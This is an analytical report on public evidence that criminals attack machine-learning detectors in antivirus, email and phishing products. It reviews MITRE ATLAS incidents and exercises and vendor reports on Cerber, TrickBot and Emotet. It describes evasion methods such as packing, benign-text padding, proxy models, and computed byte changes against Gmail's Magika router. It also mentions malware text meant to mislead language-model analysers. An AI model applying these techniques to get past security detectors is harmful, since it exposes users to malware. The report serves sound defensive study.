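# Evidence of criminals attacking the machine-learning detectors in security products

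## What is a learned detector, and what counts as a criminal attack on one?

A learned detector is a component of a security product that uses patterns learned from examples, not just hand-written rules, to judge whether a file, message or web page is malicious. Antivirus programs, email filters and anti-phishing services all use them. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers first demonstrated attacks that fool learned spam filters in 2004, and more than 11,000 papers on attacking and defending machine learning have appeared since 2021.

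People who study detectors wrote those papers. Evidence on whether criminals do the same thing to products in use comes instead from incident databases, vendors' reports, the logs of companies that run filters, and surveys of practitioners. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing where the learned part sits in a product and what would count as an attack on it, because people in the field use the same few words for very different events.

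### The detector inside the product

When a program arrives as an email attachment, the security software first turns the file into a list of numbers, called features. These might represent its size, the functions it requests from the operating system, the share of random-looking bytes, or the bytes themselves. For an email, the features might represent the wording, the links and the sender's history; for a web page, the logo, the address and the presence of a login form. A model trained on labelled examples converts the features into a score, s(x), for the input x. The product blocks the file if s(x) is at or above a threshold, τ, and otherwise lets it through.

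A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 malware-detection contest whose organisers admitted only detectors that caught at least 90% of malware and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless files. Even a detector that meets this standard misses some malware that nobody has disguised.

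Partly for this reason, vendors combine the model with other defences. Signatures, which are fingerprints of known malware, usually come first, and some inputs never reach the model because they match one. Reputation systems check how long and how widely a file, sender or web address has been in circulation. If a program runs, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches its behaviour and can stop it. Human analysts review doubtful cases. For example, one commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined blocks or allows most pages by their score and sends the uncertain ones to staff.

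The layers also limit what an attacker can learn. Facebook's spam defence, in the same study, has four layers, which check for automated activity, illegitimate accounts, abnormal patterns of behaviour and, last, forbidden content. A spammer whose post disappears typically cannot tell which layer removed it, and the system may respond differently to the same post at different times.

A model can be important to a security product without judging whether anything is malicious, as Gmail's malware scanning shows. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind explain that Gmail scans attachments in stages because running the most thorough scanners on every one would be too slow and expensive. A fast signature check comes first, then one or more routers identify the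 file's type, and finally a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs, examines the file. One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that Google has released as open-source software. The version studied reads only 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and returns a probability for each file type it can recognise.

By the strict definition, Magika is not a detector. But if it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't recognise it, and the attacker avoids the harder task of evading the PDF scanner. When the study began, Gmail ran the same version of Magika that anyone could download, so the researchers could calculate directly which bytes to change. They changed only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file. Changing thirteen bytes was enough to make Magika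 misidentify 90% of the test files across seven common formats.

The 90% figure applies only to the router. For the whole pipeline, the evidence is a proof of concept in which the researchers got a malicious PDF through to a second account they controlled. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not already recognise. They also had to get round Gmail's rules on file extensions and its older file-typing tools, which meant that some recipients' computers might not know how to open the file. Google has since put a hardened version of Magika into Gmail, and a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it 20% of the time.

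### Evasion, poisoning and proxy models

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a detector lets it through. Poisoning means corrupting the examples or user reports a detector learns from, for instance by having many accounts mark spam as legitimate mail. Apruzzese and colleagues object to treating the two as parallel, arguing that a real attacker would poison a dataset only to get something past the detector later. They are surely right about the motive, but the distinction is still useful for a study of evidence, because evasion leaves traces in the files and messages criminals send, while the traces of poisoning are in the vendor's own data, which few outsiders look at.

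The formal definition of a successful evasion is short. Let M be a model, x an input whose true label is y, and ε a change to it. The altered input x′ = x + ε is an adversarial example if three things hold:

1. The true label of x′ is still y.
2. M(x) = y.
3. M(x′) ≠ y.

Altered malware evades a model when the model catches the original file but misses the altered version, and the altered version still does its damage. If the model never flagged the original, the criminal's changes did not evade the model, though they may have evaded another layer of defense.

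Research on images usually adds a fourth condition, that ε be too small for a person to notice. This condition matters little here because people don't inspect the bytes of an attachment before opening it. As Nasr and colleagues observe, a malware file with 1,000 altered bytes that still works is as good for the attacker as one with ten. Analysts should therefore not expect criminal evasion to be subtle.

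How an attacker finds a suitable change depends on what he knows. In the white-box case, he has the model itself and can calculate how each change affects the score. In the black-box case, he can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores or verdicts. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that published attacks routinely assume free and unlimited access to the model, when a burst of odd queries to a real system would itself alert the defender.

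A proxy model is one way around this. The attacker builds a copy or imitation of the detector, trains it on similar data or on the detector's own outputs, practises on it, and sends only the finished attack to the real target. Attacks developed this way succeed less often. When Nasr and colleagues worked out ten-byte changes on Magika itself, about 90% succeeded, but when they used a single retrained copy, 35% succeeded against the original. Training several copies and fooling all of them at once recovered much of the difference. Proxies matter for the public record because most of the attack happens on the attacker's own computer, where no vendor can log it.

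### Four grades of evasion

A criminal's methods for evading detection can range from encrypting a file to running an optimisation algorithm against a neural network. It helps to divide these methods into four grades, according to how closely the attacker's choices depend on the learned model.

| Grade | What the attacker does | Evidence that would place a case there |
|---|---|---|
| Generic evasion | Hides malicious content from inspection of any kind, with no regard to how a learned model judges it | The file or message alone, if it hides its contents by compression, encryption or the like |
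| Product-tested evasion | Alters the input until a given product stops flagging it, whichever component had caught it | Traces of testing: a run of near-identical variants sent to a scanner, a copy of the product on a criminal's machine, a seller's promise that files pass a named product |
| Model-aimed evasion | Makes a change because of what he thinks the learned model looks at | A change with no evident use against other layers, together with a test showing that it lowers the model's score; or the attacker's own account of his reasons |
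| Computed attack | Runs an algorithm that optimises the change against the model or a copy of it | The algorithm, the proxy model, a query log with the pattern of an automated search, or a confession |

Each case gets the highest grade its evidence supports, which may well be lower than the grade it would get if all the facts were known. Cerber, a ransomware family, is a candidate for the third grade.

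To illustrate the grades with invented numbers, suppose a criminal has a password-stealing program that a product scores at 0.97, above its blocking threshold of 0.80. He first packs the program, which means he compresses or encrypts it and attaches a small routine that restores it when it runs. This is generic evasion, because packing hides the contents from signatures, models and human readers alike, and he would do it even if machine learning didn't exist. The score drops to 0.88, so the product still blocks the file.

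Next he makes several differently packed versions and tries each on that one product until one passes, which gives him a product-tested file. He does not know whether a signature, a reputation rule or the model caught the earlier versions, and has no reason to care.

A few weeks later, a product update catches the file again. The criminal has read that learned detectors give weight to text typical of ordinary software, so he pads the file with harmless text where it won't affect the program. He is now targeting the model, though he has only a rough idea of how it works. When that stops working too, he uses an optimiser to produce a file that is a computed attack. Let W(x) be the set of variants of the file that still function, and ŝ the score given by a proxy model. The optimiser searches W(x) for the variant x′ with the lowest ŝ(x′), and the criminal hopes that the real score s(x′) will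 also fall below 0.80.

The grades depend on how someone made a file, which the file itself does not record. An analyst given the third and fourth files without this history would see two working password stealers, each inside a wrapper with a stretch of content that does nothing. The analyst could infer little from the idle content, because legitimate programs also contain plenty of it and criminals add it for other reasons, such as changing a file's fingerprint or making the file too large for some scanners. Its location doesn't help either, because an optimiser that must not break the file has to write in the same places where a person would put padding. In the Gmail study, the edits went into comments, text fields and file names. If the optimiser chose from a stock of harmless phrases, its output might look no stranger than the hand-made padding. Even the second file could pass for either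 of them if the packing tool happened to leave filler behind.

Apruzzese and colleagues reach the same conclusion about phishing pages. They say it is extremely difficult today to prove whether an attacker made an evasive sample with an algorithm or by educated guessing, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask. They mention forensic methods that might one day help.

A contest they analysed gives a real instance. In 2021 contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them, without changing how they looked, so that they passed seven learned detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect result. They needed 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries respectively. The winning entry rested on expert knowledge of how web pages are built, whereas the fourth team's total points to automation. All four sets of pages did exactly the same thing to the detectors, and it is the organisers' records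 that separate them. (Even these records mislead about effort. The lone contestant in third place finished on day 12, and the two winners, who had used about half as many queries, on day 42.)

A criminal's computed attack would probably be recorded at a lower grade, as padding or ordinary obfuscation, so the absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it first appears. A vendor or journalist could also make the opposite error and describe a padded file as an attack on artificial intelligence when the padding had a more ordinary purpose.

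Whether criminals attack learned detectors depends on what counts as an attack. Generic evasion happens all the time, and packing tools are widely available. For computed attacks, Nasr and colleagues write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradient-based methods, the standard kind, to harm a production system. Both statements can be true, but people who have different kinds of attack in mind can easily believe they disagree. Apruzzese and colleagues recount a typical exchange with security staff who say their systems are constantly under attack. Asked whether the attacks are "adversarial", the researchers' word for attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses, the staff reply that of course they are, since to them every attack has an adversary behind it. Even NIST classifies some crudely blurred and cropped phishing pages from a vendor's logs as "adversarial examples",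 while noting that they were not made using optimisation.

### Four tests for a case

The grade measures only how sophisticated an evasion was. Deciding whether a case is evidence of crime against a working product requires answering four more questions.

*Was the actor a criminal?* Attacks by researchers, hired testers and contestants show only that an attack is possible. The Gmail study passes the other three tests but fails this one, so it is strong evidence of a weakness but not evidence that criminals have exploited it.

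*Was the product in use?* A contest entry or a model that researchers trained for an experiment lacks the layers that surround a detector in a security product. No customer was relying on the detectors in the 2020 malware contest, where the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program. The detectors they beat included the winner of the defensive round, which stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

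The hardest of the four questions is usually whether the learned part was the target. A criminal may pack a file to get past other defenses and evade the model only as a side effect. Generic evasion by definition does not target the learned part, and product-tested evasion may or may not.

An attack worked if the product let the malicious input through, at least for a time. If the attacker lowered the model's score but another layer blocked the file, the attack failed. Failed attacks still belong in the record as attempts. Vendors can write only about the evasive samples they have found, so their reports are a poor guide to the attacks that kept working.

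### A stricter definition, and an argument about risk

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a definition of their own. For them an attack is "real-world" if it happened in a non-academic setting, to an organisation that did not want it, and if the perpetrator meant to do harm. They find that most of the cases which other writers call real-world do not qualify, and they list six ways in which a case can fall short:

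1. The attacker would have had to pass over an easier route to the same end.
2. The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely have prevented it by means other than machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting with curated data.
5. Academics carried it out, perhaps even on a production system, but without malice.
6. A third party found the weakness and disclosed it to the victim, who fixed it.

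The last three bear on whether a crime took place, while the first three concern how much a defender should worry. For example, Raff and his co-authors list a fraud in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to deceive a Chinese government face-recognition system and took $77 million. This was clearly a successful crime against a system in use, but they flag it because better identity checks would have prevented it. Preventability is not part of the four tests. Raff and his co-authors also exclude cases that relied on human effort alone, so their survey favours computed attacks over the patient retesting that criminals might prefer.

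Their main purpose is to advise businesses on whether to pay for "robust" models, which are models trained to resist evasion. Such training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the ordinary kind, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust one gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If a missed attack costs no more than any other error, and leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even at

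z = A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, replacing it with a robust model would do more harm than good if accuracy fell below 94.05%, a drop of more than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should spend their money elsewhere, particularly because attackers tend to have easier options. Malware authors, for instance, can pack their files.

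The conclusion depends on the assumed costs, as the paper acknowledges. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning would justify giving up nearly 48 points of accuracy. The conclusion also depends on p, the frequency of attacks. The paper rates p as low or medium for evasion by attackers with limited knowledge, which it still classes as a realistic threat, and as close to zero for poisoning. It states that these ratings are the authors' own judgement. Because the argument assumes a frequency that the public record would have to establish, it cannot serve as evidence that attacks are rare.

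Raff and colleagues do not extend this reassurance to governments, banks, or companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. They expect evasion to eventually become the easiest route if defenders improve everything except the robustness of their models. Antivirus vendors are already in a difficult position because they sell to home users, so a criminal can buy a copy of the product and practise on it for as long as he likes.

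## What do the public compilations of incidents contain?

MITRE ATLAS is the obvious place to look for criminal attacks on learned detectors. It is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It lists techniques an attacker might use and case studies in which someone used them. MITRE labels each case study either an Incident (a real-world event) or an Exercise (a demonstration by researchers or testers).

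The July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026) has 68 case studies, numbered CS0000 to CS0067. Eighteen are Incidents and 50 are Exercises. MITRE (2026) announced in May that it would move to monthly releases, so the totals have probably grown since.

Three of the 18 Incidents concern the detection of malware or phishing, and three concern face verification. The other twelve have little to do with detectors. In four of these, attackers planted malicious code in software, models or tools that developers download. In three, outsiders used stolen access to commercial AI models, copied a model's abilities or bypassed its safeguards. Two involve malware that used a language model either to relay its operator's commands or to write them. The remaining three are the hijacking of exposed computing clusters, a misconfigured code repository at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, and Twitter users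 teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive in 2016.

An Incident does not have to be a crime, either. The actors include 4chan users, a Russian state-backed group and three Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its model. MITRE lists the actor as unknown in nine of the 18 Incidents, including all three about malware and phishing.

### Six incidents under the four tests

The table applies the previous section's four tests to the six Incidents that involve detectors or face checks.

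| Case | Criminal actor? | Product in use? | Learned part the target? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal mutants, 2020 (CS0002) | Unknown | Yes, several vendors' products | Possibly, but the motive is unknown | No malware is known to have got through; vendors labelled mostly broken files as ransomware |
| Phishing pages in Norton's logs, 2022 (CS0032) | Almost certainly | Yes | Probably, one image model among several components | It fooled that model, but the product flagged the pages |
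| Skynet malware, 2025 (CS0043) | Unknown | No particular product identified | Yes, tools built on language models | No |
| Shanghai tax fraud, from 2018 (CS0004) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for $77 million |
| ID.me benefit fraud, 2020–21 (CS0017) | Yes, convicted | Yes | In part | Yes, for at least $3.4 million |
| ProKYC, 2024 (CS0034) | Yes, a seller of fraud tools | Yes, as a class of services | Yes | Reportedly, but with no named victim |

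None of the three malware and phishing cases passes all four tests. The phishing case comes closest, failing only because other parts of the product caught what the image model missed. In the VirusTotal case, someone flooded a file-sharing and scanning service with altered copies of a ransomware program. This would be poisoning if it was deliberate, and its known effect was a false alarm. Skynet is a malware prototype containing text meant to mislead language-model analysis tools, but the text did not mislead the models that Check Point's researchers tried.

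Face checks verify identity rather than detect malicious activity, so the face-verification cases are not attacks on machine-learning detectors. They are a useful contrast because criminals clearly made money in two of them.

The Shanghai case is the face-recognition fraud that Raff and colleagues flagged as preventable. Two people bought identity details and high-quality photographs on a black market. To beat the tax office's machine-learning face check, they used software to animate the photographs and modified phones to feed the check the resulting video in place of a live camera image. The check accepted the video, and they then sent invoices through a shell company.

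The ID.me case is less clear. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, using stolen identities and forged driving licences that carried photographs of himself in various wigs. When ID.me, the identity-verification company, asked him for a selfie, he wore the wig shown on the licence. Dozens of the claims succeeded, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. MITRE files the case under evasion of an AI model, but the face-matching step was correct, because the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The check on the licence failed. It combined AI with other methods, and the record does not show which of them missed the forgeries.

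ProKYC is a tool that makes fake identity documents and matching deepfake videos so that customers can open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals. MITRE's entry first presents the attack as something a bad actor could do with the tool, then describes each step as if it had happened, ending in a successful evasion and financial harm to a victim. MITRE doesn't identify a particular exchange, account or loss. An advertisement for such a tool is good evidence that criminals want to beat face checks, but weaker evidence that the tool works.

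MITRE's catalogue therefore covers criminals who beat a learned system, so a rule excluding them cannot explain why it has no such case for malware detection. But the two crimes come to light differently, since benefit fraud leaves money missing and sometimes a defendant to question, whereas a malware victim may never learn which layer of the antivirus product failed to stop it.

### Five exercises against security products

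Researchers have evaded malware and email detectors, but the Incidents don't show criminals doing so. Five of the 50 Exercises concern security products, and in all five the researchers evaded the model they tested.

| Exercise | Who attacked | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware traffic, 2020 (CS0000) | Palo Alto Networks' own AI team | A stand-in for the company's detector |
| Machine-generated domain names, 2020 (CS0001) | The same team | A publicly available detector |
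| Cylance, 2019 (CS0003) | Skylight Cyber, an outside security firm | The antivirus product on sale |
| Proofpoint, 2019 (CS0008) | Silent Break Security, an outside security firm | The live email filter |
| Kaspersky, 2021 (CS0014) | Kaspersky's own machine-learning team | One of the company's antimalware models |

The two attacks by Palo Alto Networks are weaker evidence about products than MITRE's entries suggest. In the first, the team attacked a stand-in model, although MITRE lists the target as the company's malware detection system. The team built the stand-in from a published design and trained it on about 60 million records of web traffic. It caught about 99% of the traffic between infected computers and their operators, with false alarms on about 0.01% of harmless traffic, and the team describes its performance as similar to that of the production model. After the team removed header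 fields that such traffic doesn't normally need, the model classified the altered messages as harmless with more than 80% confidence. This doesn't show whether the messages would have passed the whole product.

The second exercise concerned malware that generates long lists of throwaway domain names and uses them to contact its operator. The team tested a public neural network that recognises such names on about 50 million of them, from 64 malware families. Without an attack, the network was more than 70% accurate for only 16 of the families. Inserting a single string into the names cut the detection rate for each of those 16 to below 25%. MITRE names the company's own module as the target, although the steps it describes involve the public network.

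The other three exercises involved products in use by customers, and in each the researchers were helped by information that the product exposed. Skylight read Cylance's public talks and patents, then found that the software's detailed logs showed how it scored files. The researchers learned from the logs that a second model could overrule the main one in a file's favour. They attached features of known good files to malware by hand, and ended up with a single addition that worked on malicious files in general. They used no optimiser, so this was a model-aimed evasion.

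Proofpoint's filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it had processed. Researchers from Silent Break Security sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a proxy model on them. They then used an algorithm to find what made the proxy rate an email as safe, and wrote malicious emails that the live filter let through.

Kaspersky's team had a harder task because the detector ran on the company's servers, but the part that turns a file into features ran on the customer's computer, where the team could reverse-engineer it. The researchers ran a collection of files through the product, trained a proxy model on its verdicts, and used gradients to alter malware until the proxy classified it as harmless. Most of the altered files also evaded the real model. This was a computed attack in the full sense, and it used only the access a paying customer has.

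By 2021 the catalogue had examples of every step a criminal would need, carried out on commercial products. But comparing the researchers' five successes with the three failed or doubtful attempts by others is misleading about their relative ability, because failed attacks rarely lead to conference talks and so tend to go unpublished. Cases supplied by vendors are instead biased towards attacks that failed.

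### What the labels leave out

MITRE's labels do not always separate researchers from real attackers. It labels the Clearview AI case an Incident, but names the actor as researchers at spiderSilk, a security firm. They found that anyone could register for an account on Clearview's private code repository, which held production credentials and the keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE reports no actual harm to the model, only that a bad actor could have used this access to cause misclassifications.

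By contrast, MITRE files as an Exercise a man's attack on MathGPT, a public website that answered mathematics questions with a language model. He obtained the site's access key and made the site hang. In another Exercise, a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant, which 16 users downloaded and ran within eight hours. The add-on only warned them, but they had not agreed to take part. It is hard to see what principle makes the Clearview discovery an Incident and these two cases Exercises.

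The label is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In one Exercise, the identity-verification company iProov's own testers swapped faces in live video, fed the result to a mobile face check, and passed it. The steps are almost the same as those in the ProKYC entry, which is labeled an Incident, but the testers at least reported a particular attempt. The Exercise is therefore better evidence that the attack works, even though only the Incident involves criminals.

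In some Incidents, the attacker evaded a security tool that was not a learned detector. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Whoever made them had corrupted the files so that the malicious code would run before the file failed to load. Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, missed them because it needed to read a file to the end. The actor was apparently malicious and the tool was in use on an AI platform, but the case fails the third test because Picklescan is not a learned detector.

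The VirusTotal case is the only Incident for which MITRE cites no source. MITRE credits it to McAfee's research team, but a reader cannot check how many files the team saw, which vendors mislabelled them or why the team suspected an attack on machine learning.

Writers who use the catalogue sometimes drop the labels. EC-Council, a company that trains and certifies security staff, calls all 57 cases it counts "real-world case studies" in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). MITRE labels 17 of the first 57 cases in its file as Incidents. Raff and colleagues complained of the same habit when they found that most attacks described as real-world did not meet their definition of the term.

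### What "Realized" means for evasion

Since September 2025 MITRE has also rated each technique by the evidence that anyone has used it. The lowest rating, Feasible, covers techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The next rating is Demonstrated, and the highest is Realized. Of the techniques in the table below, those rated Realized have at least one case labeled Incident, while those rated Demonstrated have only cases labeled Exercise. The table shows each technique's support among the first 39 cases, CS0000 to CS0038.

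| Technique | Rating | Incidents behind it | Exercises on security products behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Realized | Shanghai, ID.me, ProKYC, phishing logs | All five |
| Craft Adversarial Data | Realized | VirusTotal mutants | None directly; see the four methods below |
| – Manual Modification | Realized | Phishing logs | Malware traffic, Cylance |
| – White-Box Optimization | Demonstrated | None | None |
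| – Black-Box Optimization | Demonstrated | None | Domain names |
| – Black-Box Transfer | Demonstrated | None | Proofpoint, Kaspersky |
| Develop Adversarial AI Attacks | Demonstrated | None | Domain names, Cylance, Kaspersky |
| Create Proxy AI Model | Demonstrated | None | Malware traffic, Proofpoint, Kaspersky |

The four Incidents in the table do not show that criminals have got past virus or malware detection, although MITRE's description of Evade AI Model mentions this and the technique has a Realized rating. Three are about faces, and the fourth is about phishing pages that the product caught.

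The rating for Craft Adversarial Data is also weakly supported. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs modified to have the effect the adversary wants on the target model, but nobody knows what the adversary wanted in the VirusTotal case. The phishing logs, which support the rating through Manual Modification, are therefore the only Incident in the table where someone appears to have altered malicious content with a learned model in mind.

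MITRE also rates the technique Adversarial AI Attack Implementations as Realized. It describes the technique first as the use of published research code, and names three well-known libraries. In the first 39 cases, the two Incidents behind the rating instead involve a general tool for rewriting program code, in the VirusTotal case, and software that animated photographs, in the Shanghai case. The rating is consistent with MITRE's description, which also allows for tools made for other purposes, but it gives no reason to think that criminals have adopted the research libraries.

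MITRE rates none of the methods that compute a change, whether on the model itself, through queries or on a proxy, higher than Demonstrated. It has recorded real attackers aiming evasion at a model, but none using a computed attack. MITRE now lets defenders filter techniques by maturity. A company that filters for Realized will see Evade AI Model and could conclude that it needs protection from computed attacks, when the cases behind the rating involve stolen photographs, wigs, deepfakes and doctored logos.

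### How a case gets in, and why the list gives no rate

MITRE relies on people to bring it cases, and in 2026 it introduced new ways for outsiders to propose case studies and techniques. In February, Sundar (2026), a research director at MITRE, invited readers to help expand the catalogue at the end of an article on MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Of the 68 entries, 63 cite at least one public article, paper, talk or similar document. The other five are the VirusTotal case and four Exercises by testers at Microsoft, MITRE and iProov.

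Cases can take days or years to appear. MITRE created four OpenClaw entries on 6 February 2026 for events that took place between 25 January and 3 February. Apruzzese and colleagues described the phishing logs in a December 2022 paper, but MITRE did not add the case until September 2025. In its notes for that month, MITRE announced one new case study, submitted by a user, and this is the only one in the file with a September date. Without that submission, the catalogue might still lack its best example of evasion aimed at a learned detector.

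The 68 cases do not include the Cerber ransomware or the Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues, although the Gmail study is as strong as any of the five product exercises.

Simple arithmetic shows why nobody can turn such a list into a rate. Let N be the true number of attacks of some kind, a the share that a defender notices, b the share of those that someone publishes, and c the share of the published ones that reach the catalogue. The expected number of entries is

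N × a × b × c.

The catalogue has three Incidents about malware and phishing detection. As an invented example, they would imply 24 attacks if each of the three shares were one half, and 3,000 if each were one tenth. No published figure narrows the shares down. Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of malicious files that products examined over the same period, which MITRE does not collect.

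A single entry can cover many attacks. The 180 claims in the ID.me fraud are one case, as are the campaigns against Anthropic, which involved some 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. MITRE notes that its entry on thefts of access to cloud-based AI models covers only the first report of a continuing wave of attacks. A catalogue built this way records kinds of attack, and a common kind may appear once or not at all.

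Trends in the list are just as hard to interpret. MITRE (2021) counted 15 case studies in October 2021, and the total had reached only 33 by September 2025. It then doubled in ten months. (The dates of the early entries are approximate. MITRE's file lists one case as created in February 2022, although the attack it describes took place in December 2022.) Of the 36 cases added after April 2025, 31 concern generative AI, mostly chatbots, coding assistants and agents. Over the same period MITRE added no new exercise against a conventional malware or email detector, and the latest of the five on the list is from 2021. The most likely reason is that security researchers and the people who submit cases turned to language models, which is not evidence of what malware authors were doing.

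Two other public collections overlap with MITRE's. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI systems, and AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues weaknesses in those systems. MITRE links four of its cases to the AI Incident Database and one, Tay, to both. Of the six Incidents in the first table, only ProKYC has such a link. The AI Incident Database's title for that case describes the tool as "allegedly" facilitating fraud, which is more cautious than MITRE's account of a successful evasion. Because the collections draw on the same public reports, a case that appears in more than one is still a single piece of evidence. The same is true of the phishing logs, which appear in both the original study and MITRE's catalogue.

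All three Incidents about malware and phishing came from the security vendors McAfee, Norton and Check Point. Criminal attacks on machine-learning detectors enter the catalogue mainly when a vendor decides to write about them.

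## What have security vendors seen criminals do to malware detectors?

Vendors' own reports describe more criminal cases than MITRE's catalogue does. Ransomware gangs and the operators of banking malware have changed their files in ways that could mislead a machine-learning detector, and several vendors have said that this was the purpose. For Cerber, TrickBot and Emotet, the malware families that come up most, vendors inferred the purpose from the files themselves and published no figures showing that the changes affected a model.

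### Cerber's new loader

In March 2017, the antivirus vendor Trend Micro reported a change in how criminals delivered Cerber, then one of the most common ransomware families. Their emails, some apparently posing as messages from utility companies, linked to a self-extracting archive (a compressed bundle that unpacks itself when opened). The archive held a short script, a library of program code (a DLL) and a file that looked like a list of settings.

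When the victim opened the archive, the script started the DLL, which decrypted the loader from part of the settings file and ran it. The loader checked for virtual machines, analysts' tools and the products of seven antivirus vendors, and quit if it found any of them. Otherwise it injected the whole of Cerber into an ordinary Windows process and ran it there.

A static model, which judges a file without running it, would have found little evidence of malware. Self-extracting archives look much alike whatever they contain. The DLL was not packed or encrypted, and it did so little that it had few features. The malicious code was encrypted in the third file, which did not look like a program.

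Trend Micro said the criminals built a separate loader in response to the security industry's adoption of machine-learning detectors. Running inside a normal process helps malware avoid behavioural monitoring, but earlier versions of Cerber could already do that, so it doesn't explain the new loader.

This argument rules out only one other explanation. Encryption hides the malicious code from signatures too, and a separate loader lets criminals replace the outer files whenever a vendor recognises them, without touching the ransomware. The loader's list of antivirus products also fits the theory poorly. On a computer with one of the seven, the loader quit, so getting past that product's model gained the criminals nothing there. They may have been thinking of web gateways, or of products missing from the list. (Cylance, whose antivirus relied on a neural network, is missing, but so are many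 others.)

Trend Micro published no model's score for the old packaging or the new, and named no product that missed the files. It said the files could still be detected because the DLL was unencrypted, which let an analyst write one pattern to match many versions of it, and because the archive's fixed layout was easy to recognise. Trend Micro, which sells layered protection, advised customers against products that rely too heavily on machine learning.

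Journalists made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Trend Micro had written that the packaging "can cause problems" for static models. SecurityWeek reported in *Cerber Ransomware Tries to Evade Machine Learning Security* that the loader can evade machine-learning products, although it quoted the more careful wording further down.

On this evidence Cerber is a case of generic evasion, not the model-aimed evasion that Trend Micro inferred.

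### Harmless text and harmless code

Adding harmless material to a malicious file suggests an attack on a model more strongly than encrypting the file does, because the added material hides nothing. In early 2020 researchers found text from news stories in TrickBot and Emotet, two families of banking malware that criminals also used to install other malware. According to Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020), one TrickBot sample had snippets of a story about President Trump's impeachment in the fields that hold a program's name and description, and another had text from CNN in its metadata. Trend Micro's own researchers found Emotet samples with text from an article about an interview a few hours before that year's Super Bowl.

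Vitali Kremez, the head of the research group SentinelLabs, said the purpose was to get past static machine-learning engines. But the news site BleepingComputer said that crypters, the tools criminals use to disguise malware, often insert passages from books or news articles because security software may have whitelisted those strings. That would be an attack on a list of approved content, which need not involve machine learning.

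The choice of text doesn't settle the matter. The Emotet text was less than a week old when Trend Micro wrote about it, but fresh news has no obvious advantage over an old novel against a model that gives weight to ordinary English. Fresh text is useful against signatures, because no vendor can have written one for a sentence published yesterday. It may also have been convenient for a crypter that collected its text automatically.

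By March the crypters had switched to strings from news stories about the coronavirus. TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection* says this kind of disguise is particularly effective against machine learning, but a few paragraphs later it says nobody yet knows whether the strings help the criminals. SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* also says the tactic's effectiveness is unknown. Kremez himself said only that the strings "might allow" criminals to bypass certain products.

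In August 2020 the email-security company Zix found a CNN article about protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, inside a TrickBot attachment. Zix's *Text of Kenosha Protests Article Used for Word Stuffing in TrickBot Attachment* says the attackers meant to mislead email filters and, "more likely", machine-learning classifiers. Zix had no way of knowing the senders' intent, however, and its products caught the message anyway.

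A vendor could test whether the news text helped the malware evade detection by scanning a sample with its model, removing the text, and scanning it again. A much lower score with the text than without it would show that the text helped, but not that the criminals intended it to. Neither Trend Micro nor TechRadar reports anyone doing this. The case that criminals were trying to evade a model is stronger for the news text than for Cerber, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

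*Why Emotet's Latest Wave is Harder to Catch than Ever Before* (2020), by the security vendor Deep Instinct, gives the most detailed figures on harmless code. Deep Instinct analysed 38,000 Emotet samples from 17 to 28 July 2020 and sorted them into 102 templates. (Sheridan's press account, *Emotet Return Brings New Tactics & Evasion Techniques* (2020), gives the number as 170.) Each of Emotet's three botnets had its own templates, so a signature based on a quirk of one template would miss the rest.

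The loaders also contained a lot of harmless code that appeared to come from Microsoft's Visual C++ runtime libraries. When Deep Instinct traced one sample as it ran, only 16.22% of the code executed. The company's head of research, Shimon Oren, told Sheridan that much of the code was there to confuse anyone examining the file without running it. The company called this an adversarial attack on AI-based products.

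However, compilers often copy runtime library code into the programs they build, and a program seldom uses all of it. Some of Emotet's unused code may have got there that way. Deep Instinct does not report how much of an ordinary C++ program executes in a similar trace, which would help rule this out. The company says that the harmless code and the obfuscation have both been shown to reduce detection, but it gives no figures.

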